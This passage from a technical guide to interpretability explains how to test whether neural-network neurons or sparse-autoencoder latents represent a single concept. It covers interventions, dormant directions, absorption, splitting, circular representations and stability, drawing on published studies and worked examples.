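| Copy its value from a poodle caption into a beagle caption | The model continues as if the dog were a poodle | Where the dog is and what it is doing |

The tester should list the unrelated behaviours before running the experiment, because unexpected side effects are easy to miss. Pushing equally hard along a random direction is a useful control, since any large push can disturb a network.

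An ablation that has little effect is harder to interpret. The network may normally use the axis, but another axis may carry the same information, or later parts of the network may compensate for the loss.

### GPT-4's labels under both kinds of test

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* tested GPT-4's labels for GPT-2 XL neurons, first by checking when the neurons were active and then by intervening on them. For the first test, Huang and colleagues drew 300 neurons at random from the roughly 1,700 whose labels had simulation scores of at least 0.8. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put them into sentences. The researchers also searched a corpus for text that activated each neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether that text fit the label.

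The neurons were active on 64% of the strings that fit their labels (recall), and 50% of the strings that activated them fit their labels (precision). The paper swaps these two terms because it treats the label as a predictor of the neuron. The average F1 was 0.56, compared with 0.00 for labels paired with random neurons. One neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence.

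Any activation above zero counted, so some of the false positives may have been weak. But a high simulation score didn't guarantee a good match. Within this group, the correlation between simulation score and F1 was −0.1, though the simulation scores all lay between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range tends to weaken a correlation.

The second test replaced neuron values with values from a different input. For example, GPT-2 XL might complete "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron represents the year, copying its value from "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The actual tasks included converting miles to kilometres, comparing dates, changing a verb's tense, and naming a country's capital. The researchers grouped the labels into broad concepts, such as numbers and locations, and swapped many neurons at once, starting with those whose labels scored highest. They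 counted a swap as successful if the model gave the answer for the input that the values were copied from.

On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels did about as well as neurons chosen at random. On numbers, the neurons chosen by label did better than random ones, but still far worse than neurons whose activations correlated with the concept in the test inputs. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the highest correlations accounted for 80% of the effect. Huang and colleagues found no task on which swapping a single neuron changed the model's answer.

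That standard is demanding because a neuron that contributes a little to the right answer would fail it. So the result is good evidence that the labels were a poor guide to which neurons mattered, but not that the neurons had no effect. Individual neurons can sometimes meet the standard. For example, Arora and colleagues used one in Llama-3.1-8B to switch answers from a state's capital to the state.

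### Selective units that a network could do without

Morcos and colleagues had found a similar mismatch in image networks when they ablated units one at a time and compared the damage with each unit's class selectivity. Their selectivity index compares the class that activates a unit most with all the other classes. It has the same form as the measure on which AlexNet's butterfly unit scored 0.92.

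Selective units were not especially important. The rank correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095 in a small network that read handwritten digits and −0.428 in a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. In a larger network trained on ImageNet, ablating selective units did no more damage than ablating unselective ones. The results were similar when the researchers used mutual information, which can also be high for units that carry information about several classes.

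These results are weaker evidence about monosemanticity than they seem. As with the butterfly unit, the researchers tested only output classes, so a unit that detected fur would have low selectivity. They also averaged the damage over the whole test set, so ablating a unit that the network used only to recognise one of ImageNet's 1,000 classes would barely change the average, even if the network could no longer recognise that class at all.

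Redundancy is another problem, because other units can compensate when one is ablated. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) notes that experiments that ablated several units together suggested selectivity was beneficial after all. Leavitt and Morcos add that ablation only shows what happens when a unit is removed from a network that learned to work with it. Testing whether networks need selective units in the first place requires changing the training, for example by penalising selectivity. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selectivity matters for learning, but mainly in the first few passes through the data.

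### Latents that look separate but don't steer separately

Mueller and colleagues tested whether an axis that tracks only one concept also changes only one concept. They used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences with known values for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). They could also control how often two values, such as positive sentiment and science, occurred together, to see whether SAEs would fail to separate them.

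Most latents in Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B tracked only one concept, according to their DCI scores. The researchers then chose the most influential latent for each concept value and steered it to five times its highest activation in the training data. They used classifiers on the model's final layer to measure how the probability of each value changed.

Let $\Delta_{i \to j}$ be the change in the log-probability of value $j$ when the tester steers the latent for value $i$. The two scores are

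$$\text{selectivity}_i = \frac{|\Delta_{i \to i}|}{\sum_{j \notin C_i} |\Delta_{i \to j}|}, \qquad \text{independence}_i = \frac{|\Delta_{i \to i}|}{\sum_{j \notin C_i} |\Delta_{j \to i}|}$$

Here $C_i$ is the set of all values of $i$'s concept, including $i$ itself, so both sums cover only values of other concepts. If $i$ is positive sentiment, for example, the sums leave out negative sentiment, since making a sentence more positive should make it less negative. Selectivity is high if a latent has little effect on other concepts, and independence is high if the latents for other concepts have little effect on value $i$.

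When the concepts were almost uncorrelated, selectivity averaged 0.25 to 0.33, depending on the model and the type of SAE, and independence averaged 0.21 to 0.31. A selectivity of 0.30 means that the changes in the other values add up to about 3.3 times the intended change. Each sum includes seven to nine other values, so a typical one changed by between a third and a half as much as the target. Some latents did much better, with selectivity above 1. Raising the correlation between two concepts to 0.9 usually made little difference, so correlated training data doesn't explain the side effects.

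When the researchers steered two latents at once, the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects, with $R^2$ between 0.93 and 1.00. So the latents didn't interfere with one another, but each still changed several concepts, which a test that checks only for interactions would miss.

Part of the effect could come from the strength of the steering. The classifiers were accurate on ordinary sentences, and each was at chance on the other concepts, but steering at five times the maximum is well outside the range in which the researchers checked them. The evidence would be stronger if the same side effects appeared at strengths the latents reach without steering.

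### The dispute over dormant pathways

A tester can also search for a direction that passes the swap test. Distributed alignment search (DAS) does this by adjusting a direction until swapping along it changes the output in the intended way. Makelov and colleagues showed that a direction found this way can pass the test even if the network doesn't normally use it.

Their smallest example is a network with three hidden units. An input $x$ gives the units activations $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is $0h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3 = x$. The third unit carries the input to the output. The first also tracks the input, but its output weight is zero, so it has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning it is always zero on real inputs but would affect the output if it changed.

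Now swap along $d = (0.71,\ 0.71,\ 0)$, which leaves out the third unit entirely. The base input is 1 and the source input is 5:

1. The base activations are $(1, 0, 1)$, with a value of 0.71 on $d$. The source activations are $(5, 0, 5)$, with a value of 3.54.
2. The swap adds the difference, 2.83, times $d$, which is $(2, 2, 0)$. The activations become $(3, 2, 1)$.
3. The output is $0 \cdot 3 + 2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$, exactly what the source input would have given.

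The first unit provided the difference between the inputs and the second provided the effect, though neither contributes anything when the network runs normally.

Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. Each prompt names two people and then repeats one name. For example, Mary and John go to a store, and John gives milk to someone. The model should complete the sentence with "Mary". Earlier research had found that the model relies on whether the repeated name came first or second, and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. DAS nevertheless found a direction in that MLP that seemed to carry this position, as well as one in the residual stream. The table shows how much of the model's preference for the right name each swap removed, and how often the answer flipped. Removal above 100% means the preference reversed on average.

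| What the researchers swapped | Preference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that $W_{\text{out}}$ reads | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of it that the main later components read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP direction lost most of its effect when the part that later layers don't use was removed, and swapping the entire MLP activation slightly strengthened the right answer. The residual-stream direction passed both checks. The researchers found an even more effective MLP direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random ones. They expect such directions in any MLP between a component that writes a concept to the residual stream and one that reads it.

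Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that these effects are ordinary features of distributed representations, in which a concept is spread over many units. Real inputs vary along directions that only partly affect the next layer, so even a faithful direction can have a component that has no effect on it.

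Their example is the third unit of the toy network, which carries the input. Swapping along it gives the correct output of 5. The part of it that affects the output is $(0,\ 0.4,\ 0.2)$, and swapping along that vector gives only 1.8, so the good direction seems to fail the check. But the swap equation requires a vector of length 1, and rescaling this one to that length brings the output back to 5. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the gap larger. The misleading direction also gives 5 when its corresponding part is rescaled, so the check doesn't distinguish the two directions in this network. Their general point about parts that don't affect the output still holds, and a direction shouldn't fail just for having one.

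Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because they regard a swap that flips 4.2% of answers as basically a null result. They point out that the preference measure can fall by half when a probability moves only from 0.505 to 0.5025. The change in GPT-2 was larger, though. The model initially favoured the right name by about 33 to 1 on average, and removing 46.7% of that preference would leave odds of about 6 to 1.

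Their criticism of a second experiment is stronger. Makelov and colleagues found directions that changed the model's factual answers, such as making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but they fitted and tested each direction on a single pair of facts. Each direction may therefore only produce one specific answer.

The two groups agree on much of the evidence. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, swapping the best residual-stream direction flipped about 70% of answers, while swapping the best MLP direction flipped about 4%. They too concluded that the MLP carries hardly any information about the names' positions. The two groups disagree mostly about what a successful swap would mean if the direction plays no role in an ordinary run.

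For a single axis, a successful swap shows that someone can control the network through it. Some further checks help to show that the network uses it too:

- **Swap the whole layer.** If this does nothing but swapping the axis works, the axis may be dormant, or the rest of the layer may normally cancel its effect.
- **Use new examples.** A fitted direction should work on names, facts or sentences that played no part in the fitting.
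- **Repeat the search with random weights.** If it finds an equally good direction, the original result says little about what the layer learned.
- **Look for the components that write and read the axis.** The residual-stream direction had a cosine of 0.78 with the direction to which the reading components were most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

Neurons that the tester didn't select for their effects are less likely to cause this problem. A neuron writes the swapped contribution whenever it takes that value, although other neurons may cancel it.

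### Reading an axis from its output weights

Some of an axis's effects are visible without running the network at all. Multiplying an MLP neuron's output vector $w$ by the unembedding matrix $U$, which turns the final residual stream into a score for each token, gives

$$z = wU$$

The highest and lowest entries of $z$ correspond to the tokens that the neuron promotes and suppresses most. Neuronpedia pages list these tokens. The lists are most informative for neurons near the end of the network, where few layers remain to act on $w$.

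Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, propose a statistic of these scores, vocabulary kurtosis, as a sign that a neuron has one meaning:

$$\text{Kurt}(z) = \text{mean}\left[\left(\frac{z_t - \mu}{\sigma}\right)^4\right] - 3$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores over all tokens $t$. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 0. Kurtosis is high when a few tokens have extreme scores and the rest are close to average.

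One test used neurons that earlier research had identified as strongly promoting a single concept. The median such neuron had higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama-2-7B, and than 95% in OLMo-7B. In another OLMo model, kurtosis started near zero and rose sharply early in training, so it reflects something the model learned.

The comparison is a little circular, because the known neurons already stood out for the coherent tokens they promote. It also doesn't show that most high-kurtosis neurons are monosemantic. If only 1% of a layer's neurons represented a single concept, most neurons in the top tenth by kurtosis would not be monosemantic.

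A more basic problem is that kurtosis doesn't depend on what the tokens mean. Suppose a vocabulary has 10,000 tokens, and a neuron raises some of their scores by 1 and leaves the others at 0:

| Tokens promoted | Kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Ten words about dogs | 995 |
| Five words about dogs and five about tax law | 995 |
| 1,000 French words | 5.1 |

The neuron with two unrelated topics has the same kurtosis as the dog neuron, and both score far above the French neuron, which has one broad concept. High kurtosis is therefore a sign of a short list of tokens, and someone still has to read the list to judge whether the tokens share a concept. Avrahamy and colleagues also had to exclude "glitch tokens", which rarely appeared in the model's training data, because their extreme vectors can produce high kurtosis on their own.

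The paper mainly uses kurtosis to split a neuron. Its method, ROTATE, starts from one of the neuron's weight vectors and searches for nearby directions with higher kurtosis, which the researchers call vocabulary channels. After finding one, it masks the tokens responsible for its high kurtosis and searches again.

To test a channel $v$ on the output side, the researchers removed it from the neuron's weights:

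$$w' = w - (w \cdot v)\,v$$

They then had the model turn the weight vector into text before and after removing the channel. The channel's tokens became 87–90% less frequent, while removing a different channel made them 14–24% more frequent on average. This shows that the channels are separable in the weights, but it is weaker evidence that the network uses them as separate concepts, since removing a direction should suppress the tokens that define it. The method runs 50 searches per weight vector by default, so the number of channels isn't a count of the neuron's meanings.

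### When the input and output sides disagree

A neuron can respond to several concepts separately, but it can't write a different vector for each one. A neuron active on both dogs and tax law promotes the same tokens in both cases, and only the strength and sign can vary. Avrahamy and colleagues note the same asymmetry in their channels, where different inputs activate different input channels but all the output channels act together.

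This is how the "John" neuron in Llama can have such mixed inputs and such a simple output. The opposite also happens. Mueller and colleagues found latents that tracked one concept but changed several. Following Arad and coauthors, they suggest that the latents that best detect a concept may not be the ones that best produce it. An SAE uses separate weights for detection and editing, which is why Chanin could ruin an SAE's edits by shuffling its decoder without changing its detection scores.

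When the inputs that activate an axis don't match its effect on the output, the tester should give the axis two labels, checking the input label with precision and recall and the output label with interventions. The input label is enough for monitoring a model for poodles, but making the model write about poodles requires the output label, which should be tested in several contexts because later layers can respond differently to the same vector.

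## Checking whether the concept splits or spreads over several axes

An axis can respond only to its concept and still represent just part of it. Other axes may represent the rest, and low recall is often the first sign of this. For SAE latents, how a concept is split depends on the SAE as well as the network, because changing the number of latents or the sparsity penalty can move the boundaries. A tester therefore has to check an axis's neighbours before concluding that the network represents the concept on that axis.

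### Splitting in wider SAEs

When researchers train a wider SAE (one with more latents) on the same activations, several narrow latents often replace a broad one. They call this splitting. For example, Bricken and colleagues found that a single base64 latent split into three in a larger SAE, one each for letters, digits and encoded ASCII text.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, looked for latents in Gemma-2-2B that detect a token's first letter. In one SAE, the letter L had two such latents, one for lowercase and one for capitals. To find such splits, they fitted a classifier to the best single latent, then to the best two, and so on. They counted a split whenever an extra latent raised F1 by more than 0.03. Adding the second latent raised F1 a lot for L but hardly at all for N.

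The L split is easy to describe and may even be useful. A wider SAE can also divide a concept in a way that matches nothing in the network. Three checks help to tell a real refinement from an arbitrary one:

1. Write a label for the difference between the two latents, then have a judge use it to predict which one is active on new examples. Guessing gives 50%.
2. On an input that activates one latent, switch it off and activate the other equally strongly. If the output barely changes, the network probably treats the two alike.
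3. Train another SAE of the same width and see whether it draws the same boundary.

Suppose the invented poodle latent splits in two. If one new latent responds to toy poodles and the other to standard poodles, a judge should be able to predict which one will respond to a new caption, and swapping one for the other should change the model's estimate of the dog's weight. If the judge does no better than chance and the swap has no effect, the tester should treat the two latents as one axis.

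An extra latent in a wider SAE may come from a split, or it may capture something the smaller SAE missed. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) separates the two cases by inserting latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. If the reconstruction error falls, the latent carries information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error rises, the latent probably duplicates information the smaller SAE already had, so the SAE now adds the same contribution twice.

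Of the 1,536 latents in an SAE for GPT-2 small, 657 had no close match in a smaller SAE with 768 latents. One of the 657 responded to "make sure". The smaller SAE's squared error was 3.29 on inputs that activated this latent, compared with 2.70 on other inputs. The larger SAE's error rose by only half as much on those inputs. The network represented the phrase even though the smaller SAE had no closely matching latent, so a concept's absence from one SAE is weak evidence that the network lacks it.

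### Latents that combine other latents

Wider SAEs can also merge concepts, as in Smith's example of coloured shapes. Suppose a network stores "blue" and "square" along perpendicular unit directions $b$ and $s$, each at strength 1. Representing a blue square takes a total activation of 2 with two separate latents, but only $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$ with a single latent in the direction $(b+s)/\sqrt2$. The sparsity penalty therefore favours a "blue square" latent if the SAE has spare latents.

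Leask and colleagues looked for latents that combine several concepts by training a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. The second SAE rebuilt each of the first's 49,152 directions from about four of its own 2,304, explaining 55.47% of the variance. The parts often made sense. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words starting with a capital E. A latent for the Android operating system included a part for Californian cities. Given only descriptions of a latent's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time.

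The 55% is far above chance. In GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, the best four of 2,304 random directions would typically explain about 5% of a random vector. The latents' directions therefore do share parts, but the unexplained 45% of the variance could include whatever distinguishes Einstein from other famous German scientists.

The result also describes the SAE more directly than the network, because the second SAE could find the same parts in either of two cases. The network might build its representation of Einstein from the stored parts, or it might have a separate variable for Einstein whose direction partly aligns with the directions for "scientist" and "Germany" because the three often occur together, as "December" and "Christmas" did in the networks of Prieto and colleagues.

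An intervention could help decide between them. A tester could replace the Einstein latent's contribution with the sum of its parts and ask the model who developed general relativity. If the model still answers this and similar questions correctly, the parts are enough for that use. If it starts naming other physicists, the leftover 45% matters.

Leask and colleagues conclude that no single sparse autoencoder (SAE) width gives a complete list of indivisible units, and recommend choosing the width to suit the task. They studied only two language models and no very large SAEs, but the pressure to merge concepts comes from the sparsity penalty, so a larger SAE wouldn't remove it.

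### Why a sparsity penalty causes absorption

Absorption is harder to notice than splitting. A latent seems to represent a general concept, but it is inactive on some clear examples because a more specific latent represents the concept there instead. Chanin and colleagues prove that absorption lowers an SAE's training loss in a simple case.

Take two concepts, A ("starts with S") and B ("is the word 'short'"). B never occurs without A. The network represents them along perpendicular unit directions $a$ and $b$, so the activation vector is $a$ when only A is present and $a+b$ when both are. Let $\delta$ be the degree of absorption, from 0 (none) to 1 (full). The SAE has two latents:

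| | Encoder weights | Vector it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Latent for A | $a - \delta b$ | $a$ |
| Latent for B | $b$ | $b + \delta a$ |

If only A is present, A's latent has an activation of 1, B's latent is inactive, and the SAE returns $a$. If both are present, A's latent has an activation of $1-\delta$ and B's latent has an activation of 1. The reconstruction is still exact:

$$(1-\delta)\,a + (b + \delta a) = a + b$$

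Let $p_A$ be the probability of A alone and $p_{AB}$ the probability of both. The expected total activation, which the sparsity penalty charges for, is

$$p_A + (2-\delta)\,p_{AB}$$

This falls as $\delta$ rises, so training favours full absorption. At $\delta = 1$, A's latent is completely inactive whenever B is present.

The proof lets B's latent have a decoder vector longer than 1, but many SAEs require unit length. B's latent would then need an activation of $\sqrt{1+\delta^2}$ when both concepts are present. Absorption would still lower the total, but from 2 to 1.41 instead of from 2 to 1.

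Chanin and colleagues confirmed the effect with four perpendicular concepts in 50 dimensions and an SAE with four latents. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one concept, B, occurred only with another, A, A's latent stopped responding to inputs that contained both. A was present on 25% of inputs and B on 5%, so A's latent would have perfect precision but only 80% recall. Superposition didn't cause this, because the concepts' directions didn't overlap and the SAE had enough latents for all four.

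Absorption can also be partial. In another run, B occurred without A 5% of the time. On inputs with both concepts, A's latent activated at 0.67 instead of 1. A latent can therefore activate weakly even when its concept is fully present, because another latent represents part of that concept.

### The "starts with S" latent that misses "short"

The same thing happens in trained language models. In an SAE on layer 3 of Gemma-2-2B, one latent detected tokens starting with S with an F1 of 0.81. It was inactive on "short", although the model could spell the word and a classifier fitted to the full activation vector recognised its first letter. A latent that responds to variants of "short" was active instead.

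Chanin and colleagues looked for the latents that carried the model's information about the S in "short". They showed the model a few words with their first letters, then asked for the first letter of "short". They set each latent to zero in turn and measured how far the score for "S" fell relative to the average score for the other letters. Zeroing the "short" latent had by far the largest effect.

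That alone doesn't show absorption, because the model might derive the spelling from the word's identity. To test this, the researchers removed the fitted "starts with S" direction from the vector that the "short" latent writes, then repeated the ablation. The latent no longer had a significant effect, so the spelling information was in the component they had removed.

This component was easy to overlook because the "short" latent's direction had a cosine of only 0.12 with the fitted direction, about a fifth of the main S latent's. But the "short" latent was about five times as active on "short" as the main latent usually is on its own words, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S".

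Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and found more of it in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measure probably underestimates the problem. It counts a case only if the main latents are completely inactive and one other latent has a much larger effect than the rest, so it misses partial absorption. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because the model has copied the spelling information to a later token. The evidence is mostly about first letters, where the right answers are easy to list. Absorption of a concept like deception would be much harder to notice.

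To check a latent for absorption, a tester can fit a direction to labelled examples and collect the examples that the direction detects but the latent misses. If the misses are scattered, the latent may have a high threshold. If they cluster on particular words or subtopics, the tester should look for other latents that activate on those clusters and repeat the two ablations. In the invented example, the poodle latent misses five of the 50 poodle captions. If all five are about toy poodles and activate the same other latent, absorption is a good guess.

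### Sharding

Zhang and Wang describe another way a concept can spread, which they call feature sharding. Two latents write nearly the same direction but are active in different contexts. For example, a "colour" direction might have one latent for colour in descriptions of clothes and another for colour at the start of a sentence. Neither is active every time colour matters, so explaining the model's output would mean crediting different latents in different contexts.

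One example comes from an SAE with about 65,000 latents on Pythia-160M. One latent responds to "the", and the other to possessives such as "whose" and "'s". In the test texts, the first was active 316 times, the second 57 times, and both together only seven times. The researchers steered the model by the same amount along each latent's direction at 18 places where neither was active. This raised the score of a target word, "aim", by an average of 0.56 for the first direction and 0.61 for the second, and the two effects had a cosine similarity of 0.943.

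The two latents' effects are more alike than their decoder directions. The directions have a cosine of 0.74, so about 45% of each one's squared length is at right angles to the other, and "nearly the same direction" describes them only loosely. The effects may be similar because a noun usually follows both "the" and "whose". The latents could therefore represent separate input concepts that lead to the same prediction.

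This is one hand-picked pair, but the pattern may be fairly common. In 21.5% of pairs with similar decoder directions, the two latents were active at largely separate positions. In another 15.3%, one latent's active positions mostly fell within the other's.

The check is to list the latents whose decoder directions have a high cosine similarity to that of the axis under test (Zhang and Wang use 0.7 as their main threshold), then compare the contexts in which they activate and the effects they have. If the contexts differ but the effects match, recall should be measured over all of them together. Comparing encoder weights would miss many of these pairs, since the two determiner latents, for example, had an encoder cosine of only 0.21.

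### Concepts arranged in a circle

Some concepts may not fit on one axis. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a representation with several dimensions as reducible if, after some rotation and shift, it separates into two parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Otherwise, it is irreducible. Latitude and longitude are an example of independent parts, and separate directions for each breed of dog are an example of parts that are never active together.

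Days of the week are the standard candidate for a concept that spreads over several axes. Engels and colleagues grouped SAE latents with similar decoder directions and reconstructed activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, they found groups whose reconstructed activations formed a circle, with the days of the week or the months in calendar order around it.

A single direction can't capture the whole circle. If the seven days are evenly spaced, they have these values on the direction that points to Monday:

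| Day | Value |
|---|---|
| Monday | 1.00 |
| Tuesday and Sunday | 0.62 |
| Wednesday and Saturday | −0.22 |
| Thursday and Friday | −0.90 |

Suppose a model represents the days of the week as evenly spaced points on a circle, and a tester examines the direction from the center toward Monday. Tuesday and Sunday have the same value along this direction, as do Wednesday and Saturday, and Thursday and Friday. The tester might call the direction a noisy Monday detector, but it is one coordinate of a two-dimensional representation. The second coordinate separates the days in each pair.

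An SAE usually hides this structure. Reconstructing the circle from a few shared directions would require more than one active latent for most days, so the sparsity penalty favors many latents that each cover a short arc. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) found in toy experiments that covering a circle this way slightly reduces an SAE's total loss. A latent with a threshold of 0.7 on the Monday direction would detect Monday perfectly, and its examples would show no sign of the circle.

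### Is the circle one concept or several?

A circle of months can come from twelve separate yes-or-no concepts rather than a single two-dimensional one. Prieto and colleagues showed this in networks trained on Wikipedia word lists. "January" occurs with "February" and "December" more often than with "August", and the networks placed words that occur together close to one another. A linear decoder still recovered each month with an $R^2$ of 0.98. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) also traces such circles to simple correlations in text, with proofs for word embeddings and supporting results in larger models.

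Networks trained to add numbers modulo some $n$ (as on a clock face) also arrange the numbers in circles, even when no two numbers are correlated in the training data, so these circles need a different explanation. Prieto and colleagues call them value-coding representations, because the network calculates with their coordinates. Accuracy was 94% when they kept only those coordinates and fell to 3% when they removed only those coordinates.

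The evidence is mixed for days of the week in large models. Engels and colleagues intervened on the circles that represent the days in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, and concluded that the models use them for calendar arithmetic, such as finding the day two days after Monday. They also found that phrases like "early morning" shift a day's position on the circle slightly towards the previous day, as if the circle represented continuous time.

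Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, tested the idea of continuous time in three models and found that the representation behaves more like seven separate states arranged in a circle. These are their main results for Llama-3.1-8B:

- When they moved an early-layer activation around the circle at constant speed, later layers changed little near each day and quickly in between.
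- Clock times shifted a day by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.
- Moving halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of the hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.
- When a prompt was unsure between two days, the activation moved towards the centre of the circle, not along the arc between the days.

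The uneven response is partly due to the model's output scores for the names of the days, but it persisted when the researchers excluded those scores. Days are also discrete, so a continuous quantity like colour could behave differently. Gupta and colleagues also mention that a team led by Sheridan Feucht reported in 2026 that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts, so a model can represent a concept as a circle without using the circle for the calculation.

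If the network represents the days of the week as seven separate states, one latent per day describes them reasonably well but leaves out how the days relate to one another. A tester who suspects a circle should first plot the activations for all the related values, then check whether the words' co-occurrence in text predicts the same arrangement. Keeping only the plane of the circle, and then removing only that plane, tests whether the network depends on it. The circle is continuous if real inputs fall between the known points and have intermediate effects.

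### Curved representations and local latents

Quantities like temperature, age and colour vary smoothly, and their representations can form curves or curved sheets. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, describe two ways an SAE can represent such a shape. A small group of latents can span the whole shape, with the same group active at every point, or many latents can each cover a small region. The researchers found that SAEs tend to mix the two, with many redundant latents active at once and some much more selective than others.

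A tile, meaning a latent that covers one stretch of a continuous variable, can pass most tests of monosemanticity. For example, a latent that is active between 18°C and 23°C has coherent examples and a short label, and may have high precision and recall for that label. But the boundaries could be arbitrary, and the network may have no variable for "18 to 23 degrees". Steering with the latent can also fail, because moving the activation along one tile's direction soon takes it off the curve that represents temperature.

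To detect tiling, a tester can vary the quantity in a fixed sentence ("It was 5 degrees outside", "It was 6 degrees outside") and plot the activation of every latent that responds. Overlapping humps suggest tiling. According to Bhalla and colleagues, similar decoder directions are not enough to find the whole group. They instead look for latents that are active together more or less often than chance would predict.

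### Does the axis return in a second training run?

An SAE's latents depend partly on its random starting weights. Bricken and colleagues found their Arabic latent again when they trained a second model and SAE, but not every latent reappears.

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) lists four things that a tester could compare to decide whether two latents match: decoder directions, activation patterns, effects on the output, and written explanations. Two latents can match on one of these and differ on another, so the right criterion isn't obvious. One latent may also correspond to several in the other run, because of splitting or absorption, so a search for a single best match can fail even when the other run contains all the same information.

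Suppose two SAEs tile the colour wheel differently. The first uses six latents, each active over 60°, and the second does the same with every boundary shifted by 30°. Each latent in the first SAE overlaps two latents in the second, sharing 30° with each out of a combined 90°, or a third. No latent has a good match, even though both SAEs represent colour equally well. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that such equally valid tilings could account for some of the instability researchers have found in SAEs.

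To check whether a single axis is stable, a tester can train a second SAE with the same settings but different starting weights, then run both SAEs on the same new texts. The axis passes if one latent in the second SAE matches it in activations, direction and effects. If none does, the tester can check whether a small group of latents together predicts the axis's activation. If so, this suggests that both SAEs capture the same information but divide it among latents differently. Either result needs to be compared with a baseline, such as the best match for a random direction.

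A successful match doesn't prove that the axis is monosemantic, because both SAEs are trained with the same sparsity penalty and could absorb "short" in the same way.

### Stability in a different sense

*Representational Atoms in Neural Networks* reports that more stable SAEs are more monosemantic, but its "stability" has nothing to do with retraining. It measures whether the directions within one SAE are distinct enough to tell apart. If up to $K$ latents are active at once and $\mu$ is the largest overlap between any two directions, the condition is

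$$\mu < \frac{1}{2K-1}$$

No two directions may overlap by more than about 0.11 when five latents are active, or about 0.01 when 50 are. Real SAEs rarely meet this condition in full, so the score is the largest quantile of overlap and activity at which they meet it. The paper measures overlap with an inner product adapted to the network's activations instead of the ordinary dot product.

The correlation of 0.71 between this score and human ratings of monosemanticity was calculated from averages, not individual latents, so it can't show whether a particular latent is monosemantic. Some of the correlation may reflect differences between SAE designs. On Wikipedia text, for example, TopK SAEs for Gemma-2-2B had a stability of 39%, compared with 99.8% for the paper's own design. Within individual models, the correlation ranged from 0.37 to 0.93.

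The paper's other main result is more direct evidence on whether one concept has one axis. The researchers compared latents with HowNet, a database in which experts describe concepts using basic units of meaning. A single latent was enough for only about 1% of these units. Most needed more than six, often from different layers, and combining latents mainly improved recall. The researchers chose each combination to maximise its F1 score, so some of the gain may come from the search. Even so, these latents mostly matched only part of a unit that the experts treated as basic.
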